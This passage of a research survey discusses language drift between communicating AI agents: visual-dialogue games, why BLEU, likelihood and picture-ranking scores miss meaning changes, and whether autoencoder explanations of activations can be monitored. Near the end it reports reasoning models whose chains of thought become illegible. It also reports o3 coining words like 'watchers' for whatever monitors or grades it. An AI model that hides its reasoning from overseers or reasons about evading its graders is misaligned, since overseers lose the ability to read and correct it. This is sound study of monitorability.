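In the second invented code, the answerer's "1" meant one thing in the first round and another in the second, which can't happen in a game with one message. These codes aren't drift, but English-speaking agents could in principle change the meaning of "yes" between rounds too, and a measure that scored each answer separately wouldn't detect it.

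### Games with people

Das and colleagues tested whether people could follow their agents' conversations. Participants read a ten-round dialogue and picked their five best guesses from 16 pictures. The right picture's average rank improved from 3.70 with dialogues from before reward training to 2.73 with dialogues from after it, so the training made the conversations more useful to readers.

A second study, *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), had people question Das and colleagues' answerer about a hidden photograph. After nine questions, they clicked on photographs from a set of similar ones until they found the right one. Half of the 560 games used the answerer from before reward training, and half used the one from after it. No one played more than ten games, which limited how far people could learn the answerer's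 tendencies.

| Questioner | Answerer before reward training | Answerer after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Agent before reward training | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Agent after reward training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

*Average number of guesses needed to find the photograph; lower is better.*

People did slightly worse with the reward-trained answerer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the published error margins, the true effect could range from about one extra guess to almost half a guess fewer. People also rated the two answerers about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

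Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that gains in self-play did not carry over to games with people. The reason may be simpler than a private code, because the other two rows of the table show that training the answerer made almost no difference with artificial questioners either. Nearly all the improvement came from training the questioner, so the answerer had little gain to carry over. This also fits Das and colleagues' result, because their readers benefited from better questions as well as any better answers.

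Even before reward training, the agents needed fewer guesses than people (5.6 against 6.9), so this gap can't be evidence of drift. People also shortened their questions, sometimes to just "people" or "any cars", and the answerer seemed to do as well with these as with full questions.

*Building Task-Oriented Visual Dialog Systems Through Alternative Optimization* (Zhou, Arnold and Yu, 2019) tested the questioner instead. Six students played 600 games in which they answered its questions about a picture for five rounds, and it then had to pick the picture from 20. The students rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance to the picture, comprehension (how well a question fitted what came before) and diversity.

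The study compared three questioners. The first was trained with Das and colleagues' method, in which the reward adjusts the choice of words. The other two had a new design that also guesses a picture in every round. One of them learnt only by imitation. The other alternated between reward training, which adjusted only its guesses, and further training on human dialogues.

| Questioner | Games won (%) | Fluency | Relevance | Comprehension | Diversity | Perplexity |
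|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for words | 59.6 | 4.19 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 545 |
| New design, imitation only | 62.7 | 4.18 | 3.96 | 3.18 | 3.22 | 61 |
| New design, reward for guesses | 67.5 | 4.40 | 4.02 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 55 |

The first questioner's perplexity rose almost sevenfold from 79 during reward training, an increase Zhou and colleagues call "marginal". Yet the students found this questioner just as fluent as the one with a perplexity of 61.

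The two results are compatible because an agent that keeps to a few fluent sentences scores poorly on this perplexity, as it would on RealNLL in the relay. For a picture of bananas on sale, this questioner asked about people in three of its five questions and once asked "is this in zoo?" Its low ratings for relevance and comprehension fit this example. But the ratings don't show how much of the problem came from the reward, because the students didn't play with the same questioner before its reward training.

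Another version kept the reward for guesses but dropped the alternating language training. Its perplexity rose from 61 to 364, even though the reward never adjusted the part of the network that writes the questions. The reward altered the questions by changing a shared part that represents the conversation so far. The picture-ranking score was only 0.07 points higher than with the language training.

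### Measuring repetition

Murahari and colleagues measured repetition in several ways. They counted the different questions in each ten-round dialogue, and the questions that did not appear anywhere in the training data. For mutual overlap, they computed the BLEU score of each question against the other nine and averaged the results. Another measure, called Dist-*n*, is

$$\text{Dist-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

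If a questioner asks the same three-word question ten times, Dist-1 is 3/30, or 0.1.

Agents trained only on human dialogues asked 6.57 different questions out of ten, and agents trained with Das and colleagues' method asked 6.70. Their mutual overlap was also almost the same, at 0.60 and 0.58. Reward training therefore didn't cause the repetition. Strub and colleagues saw similar repetition in their game. Before reward training, their questioner asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row and got "no" each time.

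Murahari and colleagues traced the questioner's repeated questions to its internal state, which changed too little from one round to the next. They first penalised successive states that pointed in similar directions, but the network learnt to reverse the direction every round and repeated its questions in alternate rounds. They then rewarded changes in the state's size. With this method and reward training, the questioner asked 8.19 different questions per dialogue, and the number of questions not found in the training data rose from 71 to 449.

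A diversity score is useful only alongside a measure of quality, because it only compares strings of words. A garbled question like "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" would count as both different and new. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that their drifting pair gave more varied but much worse answers than the pretrained agents. In Murahari and colleagues' study, people rated the more varied dialogues as more fluent, consistent and detailed, which makes the improvement more convincing.

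### Guesses that stop improving

Ideally, each answer should improve the questioner's guess. In Das and colleagues' tests, the guesses improved for the first two or three rounds and then got worse, except when both agents and the component that makes the guesses had all been trained on reward. Murahari and colleagues found that even agents trained this way got worse after a few rounds. They attributed this partly to repeated exchanges, which add no information while the agent forgets earlier information.

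Drift can't be the main cause of the decline in guess quality over successive rounds, because agents trained only on human dialogues show it too. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, those agents' guesses got worse with each round, while the reward-trained agents' guesses stayed about equally good.

The drifting pair's guesses did not keep improving over the ten rounds, as they should have if the garbled exchanges had been an efficient private code. The later exchanges seem to have conveyed little, even to the partner agent. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, compare the pair's language to the private languages that some twins develop, and write that the two agents understood each other much better as their sentences stopped making sense to people.

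### Drift or poor dialogue?

Several faults in these conversations look like drift but have other causes.

| Symptom | Example | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function words | "Is a glove?" | Mild structural drift |
| Garbled sentences | "you couldn't be late teens, his" | Structural drift, often with no clear meaning left to judge |
| False answers that help the partner | "Yes, it's sunny" for a cloudy beach (invented) | Semantic drift if the agents do it consistently, otherwise a mistake |
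| True answers with an extra private meaning | "Yes" for indoor scenes and "yes it is" for outdoor ones (invented) | Pragmatic drift |
| Repeated questions | "Is it a ball?" four times | Poor dialogue, already present before reward training |
| Evasive answers | "I can't see" | Poor dialogue, which reward training reduced |
| Questions that suit the partner | Asking about position instead of colour | A change of strategy |

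The two invented examples illustrate a gap in the evidence. Das and colleagues believed that their answerer's replies were correct but unlike human ones, but they did not report checking the replies against the pictures. None of these studies isolated pragmatic drift, as the experiment with true captions tried to do. Even a repeated question could carry a private signal, which researchers could test by deleting the repeats and checking whether the partner's guess got worse.

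Odd questions can also come from instructions rather than reward training. *Game of Thought* (2026) reports that language models playing Twenty Questions typically asked questions like "Is the item man-made?" but occasionally asked more "unnatural" ones under one prompt.

### Compared with single-message games

Unlike the translation relay, where every message has a human reference, a conversation loses its reference almost at once. VisDial contains a human dialogue about each photograph, but once an agent asks a different question, the recorded human answer no longer fits.

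Researchers can still give the answerer a human question and see how highly it ranks the human answer among 100 candidates. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the average rank worsened from 5.3 to 7.1 after reward training with a single partner. This test detects a change in the answerer, but it uses human questions instead of the ones its partner asks. The questioner is harder to test because many different questions can be sensible at any point. Suglia and colleagues mention that Cogswell and colleagues (2020) set out to train conversational agents without any dialogue data, using collections of separate questions about pictures. Such an agent's questions would naturally be compared with single human questions, but that comparison can't show whether a follow-up makes sense.

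The opening caption is a further complication because both agents read a description of the picture before they exchange a word, whereas in the two-picture game the listener learns about the target only from the speaker's message. Zhou and colleagues found that further rounds barely improved the ranking in self-play, and suggested that a detailed caption was often enough to identify the picture. When the students wrote the captions, the questioner rewarded for words won only 29.2 per cent of its games, about half as many as before. The questioner rewarded for guesses still won 67.6 per cent, so its success depended less on the source of the caption.

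A questioner that gets most of its information from the caption can do well even if its language has drifted badly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had people make one guess from the caption before asking any questions, which gives a baseline for measuring what the conversation adds. Zhou and colleagues report no such baseline for their games with people, so it is unclear how many of the wins required any conversation.

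## Whether likelihood, overlap and grounding scores can certify meaning

Few of these studies use human listeners, so most claims about drift rest on automatic scores. A score would certify meaning if a good result guaranteed that a reader would understand the messages correctly. None of the usual scores does this, and a small example can show why for each. A score without this guarantee may still be right most of the time in practice.

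### Log-likelihood and a pair of swapped words

Suppose a language model finds "black" and "white" equally probable wherever either could occur, and finds the words that follow equally probable after both. A speaker then swaps the two colours in every message. The log-likelihood of a message is a sum over its words,

$$\log p(m)=\sum_t \log p(w_t\mid w_{<t}),$$

and the swap leaves every term unchanged. "A white dog is asleep on the sofa" gets exactly the same score as "A black dog is asleep on the sofa", even though the dog is black. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the score stays the same for every message.

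Real words are rarely so close in frequency, but swapping two of them can still lower the score very little. Suppose "black" is twice as common as "white", both in the language model and in the speaker's original messages. Swapping them lowers the score of two thirds of the messages that name one of these colours by log 2, or about 0.69, and raises the score of the other third by the same amount. The average loss is 0.23. A researcher could easily overlook a loss that small, because in the two-picture game the noisy-channel reranker scored 1.4 lower than the plain captioner and people understood it better.

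The swap lowers log-likelihood more where the surrounding text favours one colour. A language model would give "black snow" a low probability without seeing a picture. Log-likelihood can therefore detect some false statements, but only those that would be surprising in any context. In both versions of the translation relay, probable English sometimes left out part of the content, so high likelihood did not guarantee that the meaning was preserved.

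### BLEU and the punk on the rock

In the relay, one of the agents that Lee and colleagues trained wrote "punk" for "child". A tidied version of its message shows how BLEU treats such an error. The table counts how many of each message's word sequences also occur in the human reference, here taken to be "a child sitting on a rock".

| Length of sequence | "a punk sitting on a rock" | "a kid is seated on some rocks" |
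|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 words | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 words | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 words | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. Neither message is shorter than the reference, so there is no length penalty. The first message scores

$$100\times\left(\tfrac56\times\tfrac35\times\tfrac24\times\tfrac13\right)^{1/4}=100\times\left(\tfrac1{12}\right)^{1/4}\approx 54 .$$

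The second message scores 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. A reader would much prefer this message, which differs from the reference only in describing several rocks instead of one. Researchers often smooth the counts to avoid zeros. One common method adds 1 to both numbers in every fraction for sequences of two or more words. With this method, the wrong message still scores higher, at 64 to 19.

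BLEU is normally calculated for a whole test set, and Lee and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using it as a reward for single messages. The calculation adds up the counts of matching word sequences from all the sentences before multiplying, so one paraphrase doesn't reduce the score to zero. But this also hides rare errors. If a speaker misuses one word in a few dozen captions out of a thousand, the score barely changes.

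The score also doesn't account for how much a word matters. Writing "punk" for "child" lowers it as much as writing "the" for "a" in the same position. A word's position does affect the score. In a caption of twelve words, about the average length in the relay, replacing the sixth word lowers a perfect score to 73, while replacing the second lowers it only to 83, because fewer word sequences include it.

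BLEU has one advantage over log-likelihood because it compares a speaker's output with a reference that uses words correctly. If a speaker swapped "black" and "white", the speaker's BLEU score would fall. But a change of style could cause the same drop, so the drop is hard to interpret.

### A grounding probe needs the right distractors

A picture ranker compares the message with pictures, but it can still miss a false description. Suppose the target shows a black dog on a sofa and the distractors show a bus, a kitchen and a football match. A speaker that has swapped the words "black" and "white" writes "A white dog is asleep on the sofa". The ranker will still pick the target, because no other picture shows a dog. It will pick the wrong picture only if a distractor fits the false description better, for example one showing a white dog on a sofa.

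Random distractors seldom do. If 1 photograph in 200 fits the false description, the chance that at least one of 19 random distractors does so is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{199}{200}\right)^{19}\approx 0.09 .$$

A ranker that had always found the black dogs would then still find them in about 91 per cent of the sets, even though the speaker got the colour wrong every time. The score may have missed many errors of this kind in Lu and colleagues' version of the relay, which used 19 distractors.

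A language model that also takes the picture as input can detect the swap without distractors, if it has learnt to recognise the colours. If it gives "black" a probability of 10 per cent for this picture and "white" 2 per cent, the false message's log-likelihood is lower by log 5, or about 1.6. But the total log-likelihood also depends on grammar, length and style, so a researcher who sees only the total can't tell what lowered it.

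### The relabelling argument

All these examples involve a consistent change in the use of words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Kevin Denamganaï, proves a result about such changes for any score that depends only on how well the listener recovers what the speaker saw.

Let *S* be the speaker and *L* the listener. A relabelling σ replaces each possible message with another, and never gives two messages the same replacement. The speaker now sends σ(*m*) wherever it would have sent *m*, and the listener reverses the replacement before interpreting the message. In symbols,

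$$(L\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ S)=L\circ S .$$

The two replacements cancel, so the listener produces the same output as before and the score can't change. This applies both to success with a joint listener in the two-picture game and to the quality of the German in the relay. It is also why the swapped code in the two-button game earned full reward.

A second result is that an outside reader who takes the relabelled messages at face value does exactly as well as someone who reads the original messages with their meanings scrambled in the same way. If the speaker and listener have swapped "black" and "white", the outside reader picks the wrong dog every time, while the agents' own score remains perfect. If they have replaced every message at random, the reader does no better than with a message about something else. Messages that people understand and messages that mislead them can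 therefore get the same reconstruction score.

The proof shows what is possible, but not what training tends to produce. Agents that start with English have no obvious reason to relabel everything at once. Denamganaï notes that high scores and readable messages could still go together among the agents researchers actually train. The proof also doesn't cover log-likelihood or BLEU, because they depend on the message itself. They are vulnerable to a narrower set of relabellings, such as exchanging equally probable words.

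### Models that describe another model's activations

Denamganaï's paper tests these ideas on natural language autoencoders, a method for examining what a language model represents internally. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In an autoencoder, the speaker reads one such list, *h*, and writes an English explanation *z*. The listener reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the list. Both agents start as copies of the model under examination and first learn from explanations written by another language model. Training then minimises

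$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,1-\cos(L(z),h)\,],$$

which is zero when the rebuilt list points in the same direction as the original.

The intended reader is a person who wants to know what the model is doing, but no person takes part in training. The speaker and listener train together, so they could drift away from ordinary English and still score well.

Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that shows how little the score can reveal about the text. They trained an autoencoder that began with implausible explanations, and it ended up accounting for 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for a standard one. But a language model acting as judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard one. The standard autoencoder's figure had itself fallen from 21 per cent during the final stage of training.

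### The right conversation but the wrong details

Denamganaï tested the released autoencoders for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on 96 and 93 user-chatbot conversations respectively. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the type of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then edited each account into false versions, up to eight with one claim changed and up to eight with two. In one false version, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.

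Several automatic readers ranked the true account against other accounts, using the explanation as evidence. The other accounts described different conversations in the easier test and were the edited rivals in the harder one. A reader's score was the share of wrong accounts it ranked below the true one, so guessing would average 50 per cent.

Even a reader with no evidence can spot an edited sentence if it sounds less natural. Denamganaï therefore ran each reader again with the explanation of a different conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is the right explanation's improvement over the floor, divided by the improvement a perfect score would give. For example, a reader that scored 61.5 per cent with the right explanation and 56.3 per cent with a wrong one had a gain of 12 per cent.

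| Reader | Evidence | Right conversation | True account | True account, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| Language model | Explanation | 73 | 12 | 13 |
| Listener trained with the speaker | Explanation | 58 | 18 | 2 |
| Listener from Gemma's autoencoder | Explanation | 64 | 18 | 7 |

*Gains in per cent for Qwen's autoencoder, rounded.*

The explanations were enough to tell one conversation from another but conveyed little of the detail that separated a true account from a false one. When Denamganaï reworded the true account, the gains of the two autoencoder listeners were no longer distinguishable from zero. Results for Gemma were similar. A language model reading Gemma's explanations had a gain of 77 per cent when identifying the conversation but only about 25 per cent when identifying the true account.

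A picture ranker with random distractors has the same weakness. An explanation that mentions a fantasy adventure is enough to rule out a conversation about tax, but not to rule out an account that gets the kind of adventure wrong. The speaker is never trained to rule out such near misses.

These results don't show where the detail was lost. An explanation can't contain more information about the conversation than the activation does, and the activation can't contain more than the transcript. A simple statistical model given the activation directly gained only 17 per cent, or 5 per cent with the reworded account. Some of the detail may therefore have been missing from the activation, or hard to extract from it, before the speaker wrote anything. The readers were all models, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do.

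### Replacing the listener

If a private convention helped a speaker and its partner, the partner should get more from the speaker's explanation than an outside listener does. Denamganaï tested this by swapping the two autoencoders' listeners.

Qwen's listener had no advantage over Gemma's with Qwen's explanations. Its gain with the original true accounts was 0.3 points lower, well within the margin of error, and Gemma's listener was better at picking the right conversation. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's listener gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's, which suggests a private convention.

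But Gemma's listener comes from a larger model and may simply be the better reader. It did at least as well as Qwen's listener on both sets of explanations. Averaging the two comparisons helps correct for this, because any general superiority of Gemma's listener counts against the partner on Qwen's explanations and in its favour on Gemma's. On average, the partner did about 6 points better. When the explanations were reworded, however, the partner did worse in both comparisons, by 5.3 points for Qwen and 18.0 for Gemma. Denamganaï cannot explain the Gemma result. The evidence for a private convention in Gemma's autoencoder is therefore fairly weak. Both systems failed to distinguish true explanations from false ones.

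In a further test, Denamganaï looked for a private dialect in Qwen's autoencoder, expecting to find one, by having an outside model rewrite the speaker's explanations without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2 per cent of the way towards that of an unrelated explanation, while scrambling the original words moved it 15 per cent. Denamganaï concludes that whatever convention the speaker and listener share mostly concerns word order. But ordinary English also depends on word order, so damage from scrambling is weak evidence of a private dialect. About 5 per cent of the rewrites did much more damage than the rest, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them.

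A different experiment found a serious omission. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it named the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, and distinguishing them reliably requires running the model without the hint. A simple probe of the activation could partly distinguish them. Given one case of each kind, it would rank them correctly 72 or 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 or 87 per cent for Gemma, depending on the set of questions.

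No explanation of those activations mentioned a hint in any of the 465 cases for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma. No reader of the explanations had a gain above 8 per cent. The result depends partly on which activation the speaker reads. When the speaker read the activation at the end of the hint, Qwen's explanations echoed the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint changed the answer.

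### How well the scores match human success

The two-picture game offers a direct check, because Lazaridou and colleagues published automatic scores and human results for the same speakers. A full set of scores exists for the eight English-speaking ones described earlier and for a ninth, a second plain captioner that samples 20 captions and sends the most probable one. People picked the right picture from this captioner's messages 77 per cent of the time.

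One way to compare a score with human success is to rank the speakers by each and calculate the rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between a speaker's two ranks and *n* is the number of speakers. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For log *p*(*m*), the squared differences add up to 40, which gives 1 − 240/720, or about 0.67.

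| Measure | All nine speakers | Without the "camping" speaker |
|---|---|---|
| log *p*(*m*) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| log *p*(*m*\|*i*) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| log *p*(*m*\|*i*) − log *p*(*m*) | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Single-word overlap | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Three-word overlap | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Success with the fixed listener | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Success with the joint listener | 0.15 | 0.05 |

*Rank correlation with human success on difficult pairs, calculated from the published averages. Correcting for tied ranks changes the figures for nine speakers by about 0.01 at most.*

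Log-likelihood is clearly of some use, but much of its correlation comes from one speaker that wrote strings of "camping", a failure that is obvious without a language model. For the other speakers, it is a poor guide to how well people understood them. The plain captioner had the highest log-likelihood, while the noisy-channel reranker, which people understood best, came fourth. Giving the language model the picture as well did not change the ranking of the nine speakers.

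Success with the fixed listener matches human success most closely, while success with the joint listener hardly matches it. This is what we would expect from the relabelling argument, because the fixed listener learnt from human captions and could not adapt to the speaker.

These correlations are rough. With nine speakers, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Several speakers' human success scores are also within a point of each other, so repeating the human test might change their order.

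Lazaridou and colleagues used the same data to test whether each speaker's scores differed between messages that led people to the right picture and messages that didn't. Single-word overlap differed significantly for six of the nine speakers, three-word overlap for five and log *p*(*m*) for three. The picture-conditioned likelihood, which they had chosen as their measure of semantic drift, didn't differ significantly for any speaker. They also found that the fixed listener's success significantly predicted people's success.

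Single-word overlap is the best measure for comparing messages from one speaker but among the worst for ranking speakers. This makes sense because it ignores word order. One speaker's messages tend to have similar grammar, so overlap mostly reflects whether their content is right. Across speakers, it scores ungrammatical messages such as "mike is jenny on the the tent" too highly. It also benefits from having human captions of the same picture, which most applications lack.

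No measure predicted which of the noisy-channel reranker's messages would fail. People misunderstood only about 56 of its 400 messages, which may be too few to show a pattern. Overlap also can't detect a purely pragmatic failure, because a true caption such as "Mike has a hat" overlaps completely with the target's own captions.

### Estimating what a message says about the picture

Subtracting log *p*(*m*) from log *p*(*m*|*i*), which removes some of the effect of grammar, also has a precise interpretation. By Bayes' rule,

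$$\log p(m\mid i)-\log p(m)=\log\frac{p(i\mid m)}{p(i)},$$

so the difference measures how much the message raises the probability of the picture. A common but vague caption such as "Mike is outside" should get a low value, while "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" should get a higher one. Among the eight speakers whose messages were mostly readable, this difference ranks speakers better than either likelihood does alone. With so few speakers that could be luck, but it is what the formula would predict.

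For the "camping" speaker, the same calculation gives an impossible result. Its average difference of 162 would mean that each message made the right picture about 10<sup>70</sup> times as probable. The collection has only about 10,000 pictures. If all are equally likely beforehand, even a message that identified one with certainty would make it 10,000 times as probable, a difference of 9.2.

The formula holds only if both probabilities come from one consistent model, but here they came from two separate networks, neither trained on such text. If the messages had 25 words, a difference of 6.5 per word between the networks' estimates would account for the whole figure. In this case, the subtraction ranks the least readable speaker first.

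A difference above the theoretical maximum clearly indicates an error, but smaller errors could go unnoticed. A sensible precaution would be to use the measure only for messages whose log-likelihood per word is within the range of human captions.

### Can newer translation metrics detect small changes of meaning?

Most of the scores above date from before 2021. Translation researchers now often use learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. If these metrics reliably detected small changes in meaning, researchers could use them instead of BLEU in a game like the relay.

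*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested metrics by altering the human reference and leaving the translation unchanged. One condition introduced typing errors, and another reversed the main claim, for example by changing "improved" to "did not improve". The translation should score lower against the altered reference than against the original.

| Metric | Type | Loss from typing errors | Loss from a reversed claim | Reversals that raised the score (%) |
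|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Overlap of characters | 19.7 | 5.3 | 6 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations | 0.094 | 0.011 | 5 |
| UniTE | Learned | 0.741 | 0.395 | 2 |
| xCOMET | Learned | 0.326 | 0.073 | 7 |
| MetricX-24 | Learned | 8.10 | 1.16 | 4 |

*Averages over translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Each metric has its own scale, so losses are comparable only within a row.*

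The scores from all five metrics nearly always moved in the right direction. But every metric penalised typing errors more heavily than a reversed claim, about twice as heavily for UniTE and about seven times as heavily for MetricX-24. The comparison is uneven because the typing errors affected much more of the text, between 30 and 90 per cent of the reference. Still, it suggests that a speaker with bad spelling could score worse than one that said the opposite of what it should. A researcher studying drift also has no unaltered version of each message for comparison, and a small loss would be hard to notice among ordinary differences in wording.

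Kim and colleagues' most alarming result came from swapping names. When they replaced names in the reference with other names, chrF gave the translation a higher score 98 per cent of the time, xCOMET 27 per cent and MetricX-24 23 per cent. These figures need caution because the average chrF score rose by 43 points on a scale of 100. Replacing a few names can't make a reference that much more similar to a translation containing the original names, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in some other way as well.

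The same study raises a problem for BLEU and every other score that needs a reference. In the annual translation competitions of 2022 to 2024, annotators found at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human reference segments, depending on the languages. A speaker can therefore lose points for a correct translation when the reference is wrong.

Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, altered the translation instead, which is closer to what drift does. They made 1,031 pairs in which one version contained a single error. In one, "crow" became "pigeon" in a question about telling male birds from female ones, and in another a duke became a king. They also made 334 pairs with harmless changes, such as different punctuation. In a preliminary check, every metric scored the original translation higher than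 a version with its words shuffled, but none was reliable for every kind of subtler change in meaning. MetricX-24 did best overall.

Errors of tone and cultural reference seem even harder for these scores to detect. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), a study of translated social media posts, poor translations that xCOMET rated highly made up 29 per cent of the validation samples. Cultural errors accounted for 26 per cent of the full dataset but 47 per cent of this group. More severe errors received higher scores on average, which the paper attributes to literal translation. A word-for-word version of a joke or an idiom can be fluent and match the original closely, yet leave the reader with the wrong idea. The effect on readers resembles pragmatic drift, but the translation system has no partner with which to share a private meaning.

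Researchers can also use language models to evaluate text. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems. Older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments, and locating the exact errors remained difficult for all methods. A researcher might therefore trust a language model's comparison of two speakers' English more than its assessment of a single message.

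These studies tested errors that researchers had inserted one at a time or collected from ordinary translation systems, not messages from agents that had drifted. A drifted speaker may repeat the same substitution across hundreds of messages, and a metric that scores each message separately can't detect the pattern. Using a learned metric as a reward is also risky. Attia and Fikri found that their model's reward rose while its Central Aymara collapsed.

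### Measures and kinds of drift

The table assumes that the speaker hasn't trained on the measure in question, since training can teach it to exploit the measure's weaknesses.

| Measure | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Detects it, but also penalises good English that is unusual | Misses a new word that is about as probable as the right one | Misses it |
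| BLEU | Detects it | Responds to it, but may penalise a correct paraphrase more | Misses it |
| Picture ranker | Responds only if the bad grammar confuses the ranker | Detects it if a distractor fits the false description | Misses it unless the ranker sees the game's own distractor |
| Picture-conditioned log-likelihood | Detects it, but mixes it with meaning | Detects it if the model has learnt the distinction | Misses it |
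| Difference between the two log-likelihoods | Unreliable for garbled text | Detects it in fluent text if the model has learnt the distinction | Misses it |
| Learned translation metrics | Detect severe cases | Often detect it, but may give only a small penalty | Untested |
| Success with the joint listener | Misses it if the listener adapts | Misses it if the listener adapts | Misses it if the listener adapts |
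| Success with a fixed listener | Responds if the bad grammar confuses the listener | Detects it if the choice depends on the changed word | Suggests it if the partner does much better, once other causes are ruled out |
| Success with human listeners | Responds if people can't follow the message | Detects it if the choice depends on the changed word | Suggests it if the partner does much better than a suitable baseline predicts |

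## Language drift observed in large reasoning models

Since 2024, AI companies have trained large language models to solve problems by rewarding them for correct answers. These reasoning models write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words, before they answer. In the basic form of this training, a program checks only the answer. The wording of the chain of thought therefore affects the reward only by changing the model's answer, just as the wording of a message in the guessing games affects the reward only by changing the reader's guess.

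The difference is that the writer and the reader are the same network. If *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* a possible chain of thought, the expected reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor describes how the model writes, and the second how it uses what it has written. Both depend on the same weights, so researchers can't prevent drift by freezing the listener. A model could in principle swap "more" and "fewer" in both writing and reading without losing reward. But it learnt to read from human text, so at first odd wording probably makes its own reasoning harder for it to use.

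### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

An early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model was trained with rewards without first imitating worked solutions. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training program scored each one by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If 4 of the 16 were correct, each correct response would score about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raised or lowered the probability of whole responses, as in REINFORCE.

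During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. However, DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps over 10,400 steps of training, so the penalty limited how fast the model could change more than how far it could move from its starting point.

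For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, whereas it gradually became more mixed without the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores fell slightly with the reward. A language reward may not always lower scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model stopped keeping to the intended language altogether when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a language reward fixed this without lowering accuracy.

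Mixing languages is weak evidence of drift, and only of structural drift. The base model had learnt from both languages, and bilingual people switch between languages too, as Sullivan and Koller point out. DeepSeek's language reward can't detect semantic drift. A model that swapped the meanings of "more" and "fewer" would still receive the full reward, because both words are English.

### Unreadable text from a faulty copy

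According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found that several models wrote passages that looked like nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing those passages considerably lowered the models' performance. This suggests that the models made some use of text that people couldn't read.

Part of the evidence has since weakened. Jose had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each, and had another model, GPT-4o, rate how illegible the reasoning was. R1 ran on the servers of an outside company. In *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different company's copy of R1:

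| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |

On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the first copy was wrong 78 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent. The first company had probably set the model up badly, so much of the gibberish came from that setup rather than from R1's training. Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims.

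Jose still considers the removal result interesting, but it is hard to interpret. Cutting a passage leaves the model with a text that breaks off and resumes abruptly, which could lower its performance even if the passage meant nothing. Removing readable passages of the same length from the same responses would provide a baseline.

### Odd words in later models

Published examples from OpenAI's models are stranger than anything in DeepSeek's paper. The discussion below a 2026 blog post, *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, includes several from o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. Sullivan and Koller reprint an extreme GPT-5 passage that the testing organisation METR found during an evaluation.

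The most informative study of individual words is OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which follows o3 through part of its reward training, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model rather than to anything in the task.

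| Model | Example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" | Structural drift, with no clear meaning left to judge |
| GPT-5 | "But forging above", followed later by "Ear illusions" | The same |
| o3 during reward training | "Watchers" for whatever monitors or grades the model | Possible semantic drift |
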